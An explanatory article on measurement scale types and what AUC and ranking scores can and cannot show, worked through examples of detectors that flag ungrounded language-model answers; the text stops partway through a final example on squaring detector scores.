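# What ROC AUC and ranking scores can and cannot say about how much an intervention helped

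## Grounded outputs, detector scores and types of scale

ROC AUC, or AUC for short, is a score between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a procedure tells two kinds of thing apart. Researchers who work on language models (programs that generate text) use it, among other things, to check how well an automatic detector picks out answers in which a model has made something up. In a typical claim of progress, a team changes its model or its detector, sees the AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.90, and announces that the system is "50% better". The second score is one and a half times the first, but that doesn't show that anything in the world improved by half. The following sections cover what a reader may conclude from such a pair of numbers, and from scores for search results and ratings built from head-to-head votes.

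### The running case

A language model receives a question and some documents, and answers the question from those documents. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation when a search step chooses the documents. People then label each answer by comparing it with its documents. An answer is *grounded* if the documents support all its claims, and *ungrounded* otherwise. A *detector* is any procedure that gives each answer a number, the *detector score*, where a higher number means the answer is more likely to be ungrounded.

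This strict labelling rule is common practice. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, mark a whole response as inaccurate if a single informative claim in it goes beyond the material in the prompt. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) had earlier formalised the underlying idea by defining text that is "attributable to identified sources".

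An answer is grounded if its source supports it, so a grounded answer can still be false. If a company's annual report misprints its revenue as $4 million instead of $40 million, an answer that repeats the $4 million is grounded but false. An answer can also be true without being grounded, for example when the model correctly adds the chief executive's name from memory and the report never mentions it.

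Models can also rank differently on the two properties. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on staying within a supplied document and answering factual questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the documents and 57.1% from memory, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%. The margins of error were only about two points either way, so a buyer who wanted the more "factual" of these two models would choose a different one depending on the test.

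*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) describes a detector that measures how a sentence's probability under a language model changes when the documents are removed. The probability should fall if the documents support the sentence, and change little if the sentence came from memory or was invented. The procedure has three steps.

1. A scoring model reads the finished answer with the documents in view, and the detector records the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word).
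2. The scoring model reads the same answer again with no documents.
3. For each sentence, the detector averages the drop in log-probability per token between the two readings, then reverses the sign so that a small drop gives a high score.

Bouke ran this on RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which human annotators have marked the unsupported passages. Each output in that experiment is a single sentence, but an output can also be a whole answer. Similarly, in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detection methods, each detector assigns one number to each whole response, with higher numbers for greater risk. AUC is the main measure of detector performance.

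### Five types of scale

The labels, detector scores, AUC and counts of ungrounded answers in the running case do not all carry the same kind of information. The standard vocabulary for the differences comes from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured, and its members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that they disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". He defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals preserve the information they represent.

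An *admissible transformation* changes the numbers on a scale without losing information, as when we convert the lengths of tables from feet to inches. Squaring the lengths would keep the tables in the same order, but the figures would no longer show that one table is twice as long as another.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example | What the numbers carry |
|---|---|---|---|
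| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Football shirt numbers | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order as well |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | Relative size of differences as well |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Length | Ratios as well |
| Absolute | None (x′ = x) | Number of children in a family | The number itself |

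Each row allows fewer renumberings than the row above it, so its numbers carry more information. Stevens included only the first four rows and placed counting among the ratio scales. Later writers made the absolute type separate because a count, such as the number of children in a family, has no unit to change. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) lists both counts and relative frequencies under the absolute type.

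Ordinal scales cause the most trouble in practice because their numbers look like any others. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, gives the example of a hospital patient who rates a pain at eight yesterday and four today. We can conclude that the pain has decreased, but not that it has halved or even that it has dropped by "four", because the patient's steps from one to ten need not be equal in size.

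Stevens also suggested a practical test for a scale of unknown type, which is to change its values in progressively rougher ways and see whether it still serves its purpose. If it still does after adding a constant to every value, it is not a ratio scale. If it still does after squaring or cubing the values, it is not even an interval scale, and if it still does after swapping any two values, it is only nominal.

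### Why 20 degrees is not twice 10 degrees

Temperature shows why ratios can mislead on some scales. The formula F = (9/5)C + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and because it has the form ax + b, the scale type is interval. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives an example with 20 and 10 degrees Celsius, which have a ratio of 2. The same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, which have a ratio of 1.36. "Twice as hot" is therefore true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, because adding 32 moves the zero.

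To say how many times as hot one temperature is as another, we need a scale whose zero is physically real. The Kelvin scale starts at the absence of thermal motion. On that scale, 20 °C and 10 °C are about 293 K and 283 K, so the first is roughly 1.04 times as hot as the second.

Differences behave better. Suppose Rome is at 20°C and Oslo at 10°C today, while a month ago they were at 12°C and 7°C. The gap between the cities was 5 degrees and is now 10, so it has doubled. In Fahrenheit the gaps are 9 and 18, and the gap has again doubled. This holds for every interval scale, as a line of algebra shows. Replace each value x by ax + b and take the ratio of two differences:

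[(ap + b) − (aq + b)] / [(ar + b) − (as + b)] = a(p − q) / a(r − s) = (p − q) / (r − s)

When one difference is divided by another, the constant b cancels within each difference and a cancels in the division. An interval scale therefore supports the claim that one change was twice another, but not the claim that one level is twice another. An ordinal scale doesn't support the claim about changes, because renumbering can stretch one part of the range more than another.

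### The detector's score and the summary of the detector

People who ask whether "the score" is ordinal often don't distinguish the number a detector gives each answer from a summary such as AUC, which describes how the detector performed over a whole set of labelled answers.

Suppose that removing the documents lowers the log-probability of three sentences by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 per token, so Bouke's detector gives them scores of −2.0, −1.0 and −0.1. These drops form a ratio scale when they are used to measure how much the documents raised each sentence's log-probability, because zero means that the documents made no difference on average, and changing from natural logarithms to base 2 only multiplies every drop by about 1.44.

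The same numbers are much weaker as measurements of how likely each sentence is to be ungrounded. Bouke treats the drop as evidence of dependence, not as a definition of support, because a model may already know a supported fact, several passages may repeat it, or the topic alone may make the wording probable. The method doesn't guarantee that the step from −2.0 to −1.0 adds as much risk as an equal step elsewhere. Cubing scores of −2.0, −1.0 and −0.1 gives −8, −1 and −0.001, but a reviewer who checks the most suspicious sentences first would still work through them in the same order, so by Stevens's test the score is ordinal as a measure of that risk.

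Some detectors produce a number that looks like a probability, which can be useful. If people find that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are ungrounded, and likewise for the other values, the score is *calibrated* and can be read as a probability. But calibration and correct ranking are separate properties. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports AUC because calibration does not establish whether scores rank predictions correctly. Correct ranking does not establish calibration either. For example, cubing calibrated scores turns 0.8 into 0.512, which spoils the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged.

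AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ungrounded output scores higher than a randomly chosen grounded one, so it depends only on the order of the detector scores. Much of its appeal is that it can compare detectors without converting their scores to the same units, even if one reports a drop in log-probability and another a number between 0 and 1.

Although the scores are ordinal, the AUC computed from them is not, because it is a share of pairs and a share has a fixed meaning. Across six scoring models, Bouke's detector reached an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, so it put about 72 to 75 of every 100 such pairs in the right order. In the opening example, the figure rose from 60 pairs to 90. Because the scale is absolute, it is meaningful to say that 50% more pairs were in the right order.

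"A 50% better detector" is a different kind of claim because it is about the quality of detection, which has no defined zero or unit. A detector that assigns scores at random ranks about half the pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.50. The margin above that baseline rises from 0.10 to 0.40, which makes the detector "four times as good". The share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 40% to 10%, which makes it "75% less bad". All three figures describe the same change in AUC, from 0.60 to 0.90. Without further assumptions about how the scores are distributed, we can conclude only that the detector got better at ranking these outputs.

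Pedersen and colleagues describe the same split in memory research. The share of words people recall is an absolute number, but most researchers would hesitate to treat it as more than an ordinal indicator of memory strength.

### The type depends on what the number stands for

We therefore cannot say what scale type a number has without specifying how it is used. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) makes this argument against Stevens with the example of a raffle. The organisers of a reception handed out tickets numbered from 1 as guests arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared 126 with her own ticket to see whether she had won, which uses the number as a label. She then remarked that the room did not seem to hold 126 people, which uses it as a count. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had come too early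 to win, which uses only the order. With data on how regularly guests arrived, he could have used the difference of 70 tickets to estimate how much later he should have come.

Velleman and Wilkinson mainly object to using scale types to rule out statistical methods in advance, and statisticians and measurement theorists still disagree about that. Their narrower point is hard to dispute, and Stevens's own later work is consistent with it. His 1959 table, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, puts raw scores on an ordinal scale and counts on a ratio scale, although a raw test score is usually a count of correct answers.

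Moffat also gives the example of professorial ranks, which are ordinal. A university attaches a salary to each rank, and an average salary in dollars makes sense because the university pays those dollars. Dollars may still be a poor measure of something else, such as satisfaction, since a junior professor might gain as much from a rise of $50 a week as a better-paid colleague gains from $100.

In the running case, a team tests a model on 200 questions and finds 40 ungrounded answers, then finds 20 after some new training. The number of ungrounded answers on this test has halved, whatever units are used. But the team probably wants to measure the model's tendency to make things up. Suppose each question has its own threshold, and the model invents something whenever its tendency exceeds that threshold. The count then rises with the tendency, but how fast it rises depends on the questions.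 If 20 questions have thresholds between the old tendency and the new one, the count falls from 40 to 20. If another set of 200 questions also gives a count of 40 before training but has only five thresholds in that range, the count falls to 35 for the same change in the model. The count is therefore an ordinal measure of the tendency, which means it can show which model invents less but not how much less.

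Even the order is meaningful only if the count reflects that tendency and little else. A model can lower its count by becoming vague. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that the company "faced challenges". That reply is fully grounded but useless, so they disqualify such responses and score them as inaccurate. The result also depends on whether sentences or answers are counted. Bouke sampled 600 RAGTruth answers so that exactly half contained unsupported material, but only 534 of the 4,191 sentences in those answers, or about 13%, were unsupported. If every bad answer had two unsupported sentences, a training change that removed one from each would halve the number of unsupported sentences but leave the number of bad answers unchanged.

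## Comparisons that change when a scale is stretched

Measurement theorists call a claim about scores *meaningful* if no admissible transformation can change whether it is true. A claim that isn't meaningful in this technical sense can still be clear and true of one set of scores, but another researcher with an equally good scale could find it false.

### Testing a claim

The test has four steps.

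1. Write the claim as a statement about numbers.
2. Decide what the numbers stand for, and which renumberings would represent it equally well.
3. Apply one of those renumberings to every number in the claim.
4. Check whether the claim is still true.

One renumbering that turns a true claim false is enough to reject it. Accepting a claim takes an argument that covers every admissible renumbering.

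Suppose reviewers grade how closely a model's answers keep to their documents, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and we trust only the order of the grades. After some training, model A moves from 3 to 5 and model B from 1 to 2. A now scores higher than B, 5 to 2, and has gained twice as much, 2 points to 1. If we renumber the grades as 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which keeps their order, A still scores higher than B, 8 to 5, as it would under any other renumbering that keeps the order. But A's gain is now 2 points and B's is 4, so B has gained twice as much as A.

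| Claim | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A gained more than B | Only in special cases | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A gained twice as much as B | Not meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A's mean is higher than B's | Only in special cases | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| A's score is twice B's | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Meaningful |

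Leading journals have published claims that fail this test. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a 2022 article which reported that giving people $10,000 brought those in poorer countries "three times more happiness" than those in richer ones. They object that this treats happiness as having a ratio scale, as length does. The claim compares two gains, so strictly it needs only an interval scale, but they see no evidence for that either, since nobody has shown that the many existing measures of happiness are related by a linear formula, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. They imagine a policymaker who moves aid from one country to another because of the threefold figure. A follow-up study using a different happiness scale could then find that the programme had lowered happiness overall.

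### When averages change places

Stretching a scale of ordinal grades can change even which of two systems has the higher average. Suppose three judges give A the grades 3, 3 and 3, and give B the grades 1, 2 and 5. A has the higher mean, 3 to 2.67. If we renumber the top grade from 5 to 9, the grades keep their order and no judge has changed an opinion, but B's mean becomes (1 + 2 + 9)/3 = 4 and B leads by 4 to 3.

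Stretching a scale can also change the result of a significance test. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) describes a mathematics test whose scores give only the order of the children. Squaring the scores keeps that order. But a t test, which checks whether two means differ by more than chance would explain, may show that boys outperform girls on the original scores and show no significant difference on the squared ones.

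When the number of ratings is odd, the median avoids the problem because it is one of the grades the judges gave. A's median is 3 and B's is 2, and renumbering the grades cannot reverse their order. When the number is even, the usual median averages the two middle grades, so renumbering can again change the ranking. Pedersen and colleagues write that ranking by geometric means is also independent of the choice of ordinal scale, but the same example shows that it is not. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, which is 3 for A and about 2.15 for B. If the top grade is renumbered as 16, B's geometric mean becomes the cube root of 32, about 3.17, which puts B ahead. The measurement theorist R. Duncan Luce, whom Velleman and Wilkinson quote, ruled out both kinds of mean for ordinal scales in 1959.

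Some leads on the mean are safe from every renumbering. To see which, think of each rating as climbing a staircase. Every rating starts at the lowest grade and adds one step for each further grade it reaches, so

mean = value of grade 1 + the sum, over grades 2 to 5, of (size of the step up to that grade) × (share of ratings that reach it).

In the judges' example, the ratings reach these grades:

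| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3, 3) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| B (1, 2, 5) | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

If s₂ is the step from grade 1 to grade 2, s₃ the step from grade 2 to grade 3, and so on, A's lead is (s₂ + 2s₃ − s₄ − s₅)/3. When every step is 1, the lead is 1/3. Renumbering the top grade from 5 to 9 makes the last step 5, and the lead becomes (1 + 2 − 1 − 5)/3 = −1.

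The minus signs make the reversal possible. If A's share is at least as large as B's at every grade, and larger at one or more, there are no minus signs and A's mean is higher whatever the sizes of the steps. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. For example, a system with grades 2, 3 and 5 dominates B because its share is at least as large at every grade and larger at grades 2 and 3. If B's share is larger than A's at even one grade, a big enough step up to that grade will put B ahead.

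A scale with only two labels, "grounded" and "ungrounded", has a single step, so renumbering the labels without changing their order cannot reverse a comparison between two shares of grounded answers.

### Gains that depend on the scale

Comparing two gains is harder, even with simple shares. Suppose a team gives two models the same training and wants to know which one the training helped more. The share of grounded answers rises from 50% to 60% in the weaker model and from 90% to 94% in the stronger one.

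The weaker model gained 10 percentage points and the stronger model gained 4. Many statisticians would compare log-odds instead. The odds are the grounded share divided by the ungrounded share, so 60% gives odds of 60/40, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

- Weaker model: ln(60/40) − ln(50/50) = 0.41 − 0 = 0.41
- Stronger model: ln(94/6) − ln(90/10) = 2.75 − 2.20 = 0.55

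The stronger model gained more on this scale. It also had the larger proportional drop in ungrounded answers, from 10% to 6% (two fifths), compared with 50% to 40% (a fifth) in the weaker model.

Log-odds rise whenever the share rises, so they keep the order of all four results, but they stretch differences near 0% and 100% relative to those in the middle. This can be useful if the team cares about the model's underlying tendency to stay grounded. If most questions are of middling difficulty, a model at 90% narrowly fails few questions, so the same improvement in tendency raises its share less than it would at 50%. Log-odds correct for this exactly if the difficulties follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. The team would need evidence for that distribution before treating log-odds as the true scale.

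Two factors *interact* when the effect of one depends on the other, as the effect of training here seems to depend on the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that some interactions tell us little about what lies behind the scores. He imagined a memory experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is steeper under one condition than another. Whether forgetting is really faster under that condition depends on how the quality of a stored memory relates to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all of them rising, so that better memory always means better recall. The difference in forgetting remains with two of the curves, vanishes with another and reverses with the last, and the data could not show which curve was right.

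An interaction is *removable* if some order-preserving transformation of the score makes the two effects equal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from driving. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and going from 60 to 70 both add 10 km/h, but on a 100 km trip the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14.

#### Why crossovers are safe

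Some interactions do hold on every scale. Suppose training lifts model A from 50% to 70% and model B from 55% to 60%, so that A starts behind and finishes ahead. A's gain covers the whole range of B's gain and more, so it remains larger however the scale is stretched. "A gained more than B" is therefore meaningful here even on an ordinal scale. The interaction also holds when training helps one model and harms the other, because stretching the scale cannot turn a gain into a loss.

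Researchers call both cases *crossover* interactions because the plotted lines cross for at least one choice of which factor goes on the horizontal axis. Šimkovic and Träuble (2021), in *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, explain in general terms that a crossing interaction fixes the order of the values, which every order-preserving transformation leaves unchanged.

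Without a crossover, each model's gain covers part of the scale that the other's does not. The gains from 50 to 60 and from 90 to 94 do not overlap at all. Gains from 50 to 70 and from 60 to 75 would overlap, but only the first would cover 50 to 60 and only the second would cover 70 to 75. We can make either gain the larger one by stretching the part of the scale that only it covers.

The lines can also touch without crossing, as when training improves one model and has exactly zero effect on the other. In principle, no transformation can remove this interaction, because equal scores stay equal after any transformation. Wagenmakers and colleagues still label these cases "borderline", because failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. For example, training may have improved a model that scores 100% both before and after, if the test was too easy to show the improvement.

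An experiment with two factors at two levels each gives three effects, which here are the average effect of training, the average difference between the models, and the interaction. According to *Buy three but get only two*, the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the crossover example, the smallest is the difference between the models. A averages 60% and B averages 57.5%, but a different scale could put B ahead. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that researchers can choose their conditions so that the effect they care about will not be the smallest.

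Psychologists have largely overlooked this. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave 100 people, mostly graduate students and professors of psychology, made-up results with a conclusion about the mental process behind them. Only four of them recognised in their written explanations that the removable interaction depended on the scale. The team also found 66 statistically significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. They judged almost half of the 66 by eye because the articles did not report enough statistics.

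If a study's conclusion depends on the scale, repeating the study on that scale will not reveal the problem, and a larger sample will make researchers more confident in the same conclusion.

#### Choosing the scale that fits the decision

Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company of 10,000 employees that tests a mentoring programme meant to reduce quitting. Mentoring cuts the chance of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site staff.

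| Measure of the effect | Remote staff | On-site staff | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in percentage points | 3.4 | 13.9 | On-site |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.46 | 0.59 | Remote |
| Relative fall in risk | 76% | 30% | Remote |

Academic fields differ on which row to use. Psychologists tend to interpret the log-odds, while an editorial in the *American Sociological Review* told sociologists not to. Rohrer and Arslan choose based on the decision to be made. A company that can mentor only some of its staff and wants to lose as few people as possible should look at percentage points and mentor the on-site staff. If it cares about the dissatisfaction behind the resignations, perhaps because it expects conditions on site to return to normal, the log-odds may be the better guide, provided the model behind them is right.

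The team with two models can reason in the same way. If each model answers 1,000 questions a day, the training produces 100 more grounded answers a day from the weaker model and 40 more from the stronger one. A team that can train only one model would be right to act on these counts, but they don't measure which model the training taught more.

Psychologists have found real data in which the conclusion depends on the choice of scale. People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, and the effect of repetition looks largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two earlier sets of experimental data to test whether repetition works differently on such statements. In their model, each statement has a hidden plausibility, people's impressions of it follow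 a bell curve centred on that value with a standard deviation of 0.5, and they answer "true" if their impression exceeds 0.5.

Suppose repetition adds 0.4 to the plausibility of every statement. A statement with a plausibility of 0.5 goes from 50% "true" answers to 79%, a gain of 29 points. One with a plausibility of −0.5 goes from 2% to 12%, a gain of about 9 points. The second gain is smaller because most people's impressions of that statement were too far below the cut-off for an extra 0.4 to bring them above it. Aktepe and Heck conclude that a constant effect on the hidden scale may explain the pattern in the percentages.

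### Scores that need every step to be right

Some scoring rules stretch the scale themselves. Suppose a 20-step task counts as a success only if every step is right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then succeeds at the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.70 | about 1 in 1,250 |
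| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 24 percentage points to the share of completed tasks, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds another 46. At lower accuracies, a model can improve from 50% to 70% of steps correct while its score on a test of a few hundred tasks stays at zero.

The strict rule for grounded answers works the same way, because a single unsupported claim makes the whole answer ungrounded. The table also applies to answers with 20 claims if "steps" is read as "claims". With only five claims per answer, the same three accuracies of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 would give 59%, 77% and 95% grounded answers, so the improvements from 0.90 to 0.95 and from 0.95 to 0.99 would each add about 18 points.

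This arithmetic became part of a dispute about whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rules had produced many of these jumps. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models on arithmetic. Accuracy rose sharply with model size when only an exactly correct answer counted, but the improvement was gradual when the score was the number of tokens separating the model's answer from the correct one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

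Jason Wei answered in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the exact answer is what matters for some tasks, such as addition, where a nearly right sum is still wrong. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On several tests, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even with scores that give partial credit. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. At some sizes, some runs learned the task and others did not, so a gradual change in the odds of success could look like a jump in any one series of models.

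The scoring rule therefore explains some of the jumps but probably not all of them. Both sides also need at least an interval scale of ability, because calling progress "sudden" or "gradual" means comparing the sizes of different improvements. There is no better reason to treat a count of wrong tokens as an interval scale than to treat a count of exact answers as one. A truly flat stretch would stay flat under every transformation of the scale, but a test of ordinary length is too short to distinguish a success rate of zero from a rate of one in a thousand.

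### The dispute over Stevens's rules

In 1951 Stevens also listed the statistics that researchers may compute on each type of scale. He allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal data but required at least an interval scale for means and standard deviations. Textbooks turned the list into charts for choosing a statistical test. Velleman and Wilkinson complained in 1993 that some computer packages would not run an analysis unless the user had declared a suitable scale type.

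The best-known attack is a two-page story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), in which a retired professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a vending machine. The numbers form a nominal scale because they only identify the players. The first-year students complain that theirs are too low, so the professor consults a statistician, who calculates averages. The numbers in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 bought by the first-years have a mean of 50.3. The mean of 1,600 random draws typically misses the true mean by 16/√1600 = 0.4, so a gap of 4 is ten times the typical miss. Even without assuming a bell curve, the chance of a gap that large is below 1 in 100, so somebody had probably tampered with the machine. When the professor protests that nobody may add such numbers, the statistician replies that "the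 numbers don't remember where they came from".

Opponents of Stevens have cited the story ever since. Zand Scholten and Borsboom accept the statistician's conclusion but point out that it concerns the machine. The shirt numbers are only labels for the players, so we can't learn anything about who the players are from their mean. But the mean does measure how biased the machine is towards low numbers, and they prove that it does so on an interval scale. In their proof, numbers are drawn alternately from two machines, which gives a bias halfway between those of the two machines. On this reading, the statistician followed Stevens's principle without knowing it. Lord conceded a year later that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold regardless of the scale should use methods based on order.

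Velleman and Wilkinson make the more practical objection that the rules do not work. Researchers who obey them often convert their data to ranks, which throws away information. Statistics that the rules forbid have repeatedly led to useful results, as Stevens admitted when he allowed them "a kind of pragmatic sanction". The statistician John Tukey thought the rules dangerous because they demand certainty about the scale, when all knowledge rests on some approximation.

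Šimkovic and Träuble describe an analysis of 47 experiments that timed how long infants looked at pictures. With the raw times, 15 experiments showed a significant difference between two conditions. With the logarithms of the times, which keep the same order, five more did and one no longer did. Changing the scale therefore changed the conclusion in six of the 47 experiments, or about one in eight.

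Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the quarrel to two ideas of what measurement is for. On the *representational* view, numbers stand for relations between real things, such as one rod being longer than another, and a conclusion should not depend on which of several equally good sets of numbers we picked. On the *operational* view, the measuring procedure gives the numbers their meaning, and their use is justified by how useful they are, especially for prediction. A team that uses average reviewer grades to forecast customer complaints can calculate whatever it likes, because it can check the forecast against the actual complaints. But a successful forecast isn't enough to establish how much closer one model stays to its sources than another.

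Defenders of measurement theory can therefore accept that anyone may compute any statistic on any numbers. A mean of 3 is higher than a mean of 2.67, and a t test correctly measures how surprising that difference would be under its assumptions. A writer makes a mistake if they then treat a fact about the grades as a fact about the quality the grades are meant to measure. Zand Scholten and Borsboom suggest dropping the idea of forbidden tests and instead judging whether the inference is valid.

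Researchers also often know more than the order of their grades, though less than an interval scale requires. Larroulet Philippi argues in *On Measurement Scales* that the line between ordinal and interval scales is too coarse for this reason. In the example of the three judges, A's lead over B was (s₂ + 2s₃ − s₄ − s₅)/3, which is positive whenever the largest step between neighbouring grades is less than one and a half times the smallest. Renumbering the top grade as 9 broke this limit by making the last step five times as large as the others. If the judges can establish that their steps stay within the limit, A's lead stands without the assumption that the steps are equal.

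## How ROC AUC is computed from grounded and ungrounded outputs

A small example shows how AUC is calculated. People have labelled nine answers, and a detector has scored them:

- Ungrounded answers: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3
- Grounded answers: 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1

The detector mostly gives the ungrounded answers higher scores, but one grounded answer scores 0.7, above two of the ungrounded ones, and one ungrounded answer scores only 0.3.

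### Sweeping the threshold

To act on the scores, a team has to choose a threshold and flag every answer that reaches it. At a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags the answers that scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. These include three of the four ungrounded answers, so the *true positive rate* is 0.75. They also include one of the five grounded answers, so the *false positive rate* is 0.20. As the threshold falls, both rates rise towards 1.

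| Threshold | Ungrounded answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
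| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve) plots the last two columns, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. As the threshold falls, the curve goes up by a quarter at each ungrounded answer and right by a fifth at each grounded one. A perfect detector's curve would go straight up the left side and then along the top. A detector that scores at random flags about the same share of both classes at every threshold, so its curve stays near the diagonal.

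Particle physicists often draw the ROC curve with the true positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true negative rate on the vertical axis (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026, *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*). This changes the curve's orientation but not the area under it.

The area under the curve divides into five columns, one for each grounded answer. Each column is 0.2 wide, and their heights are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.00. The average height is 0.80 and the full width is 1, so the AUC is 0.80. AUC is therefore the average true positive rate across all false positive rates. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) discusses this interpretation among others.

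### Counting pairs

We can get the same number by counting pairs instead of drawing a curve. The first column belongs to the grounded answer that scored 0.7, and its height is 0.50 because two of the four ungrounded answers scored higher. The other columns work the same way, so the area is the fraction of pairs in the right order, meaning that the ungrounded answer has the higher score. Four ungrounded and five grounded answers make 20 pairs in total.

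| Ungrounded score | Grounded scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 2 |

The total is 16 of 20, or 0.80. Two answers can also have the same score, and such a tie counts as half a pair. For m ungrounded and n grounded outputs, the general formula is

AUC = (pairs with the ungrounded output higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

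The numerator of this fraction is the Mann–Whitney statistic, U, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil explained its link to the ROC curve in a 1982 paper for radiologists.

We can also compute U from ranks alone. If we number the nine answers from 1 for the lowest score to 9 for the highest, the ungrounded ones have ranks 9, 8, 6 and 3, which add up to 26. The lowest possible total for four answers is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and U is the difference, 26 − 10 = 16.

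An AUC of 0.80 from only nine answers is weak evidence that a detector works. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine ranks belong to the ungrounded answers, and 12 of them put at least 16 of the 20 pairs in the right order. A detector that scored at random would therefore reach an AUC of at least 0.80 about one time in ten, so a real test needs many more outputs and a margin of error.

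### Squaring the scores

Squaring the nine scores gives these values:

- Ungrounded answers: 0.81, 0.64, 0.36, 0.09
- Grounded answers: 0.49, 0.25, 0.16, 0.04, 0.01

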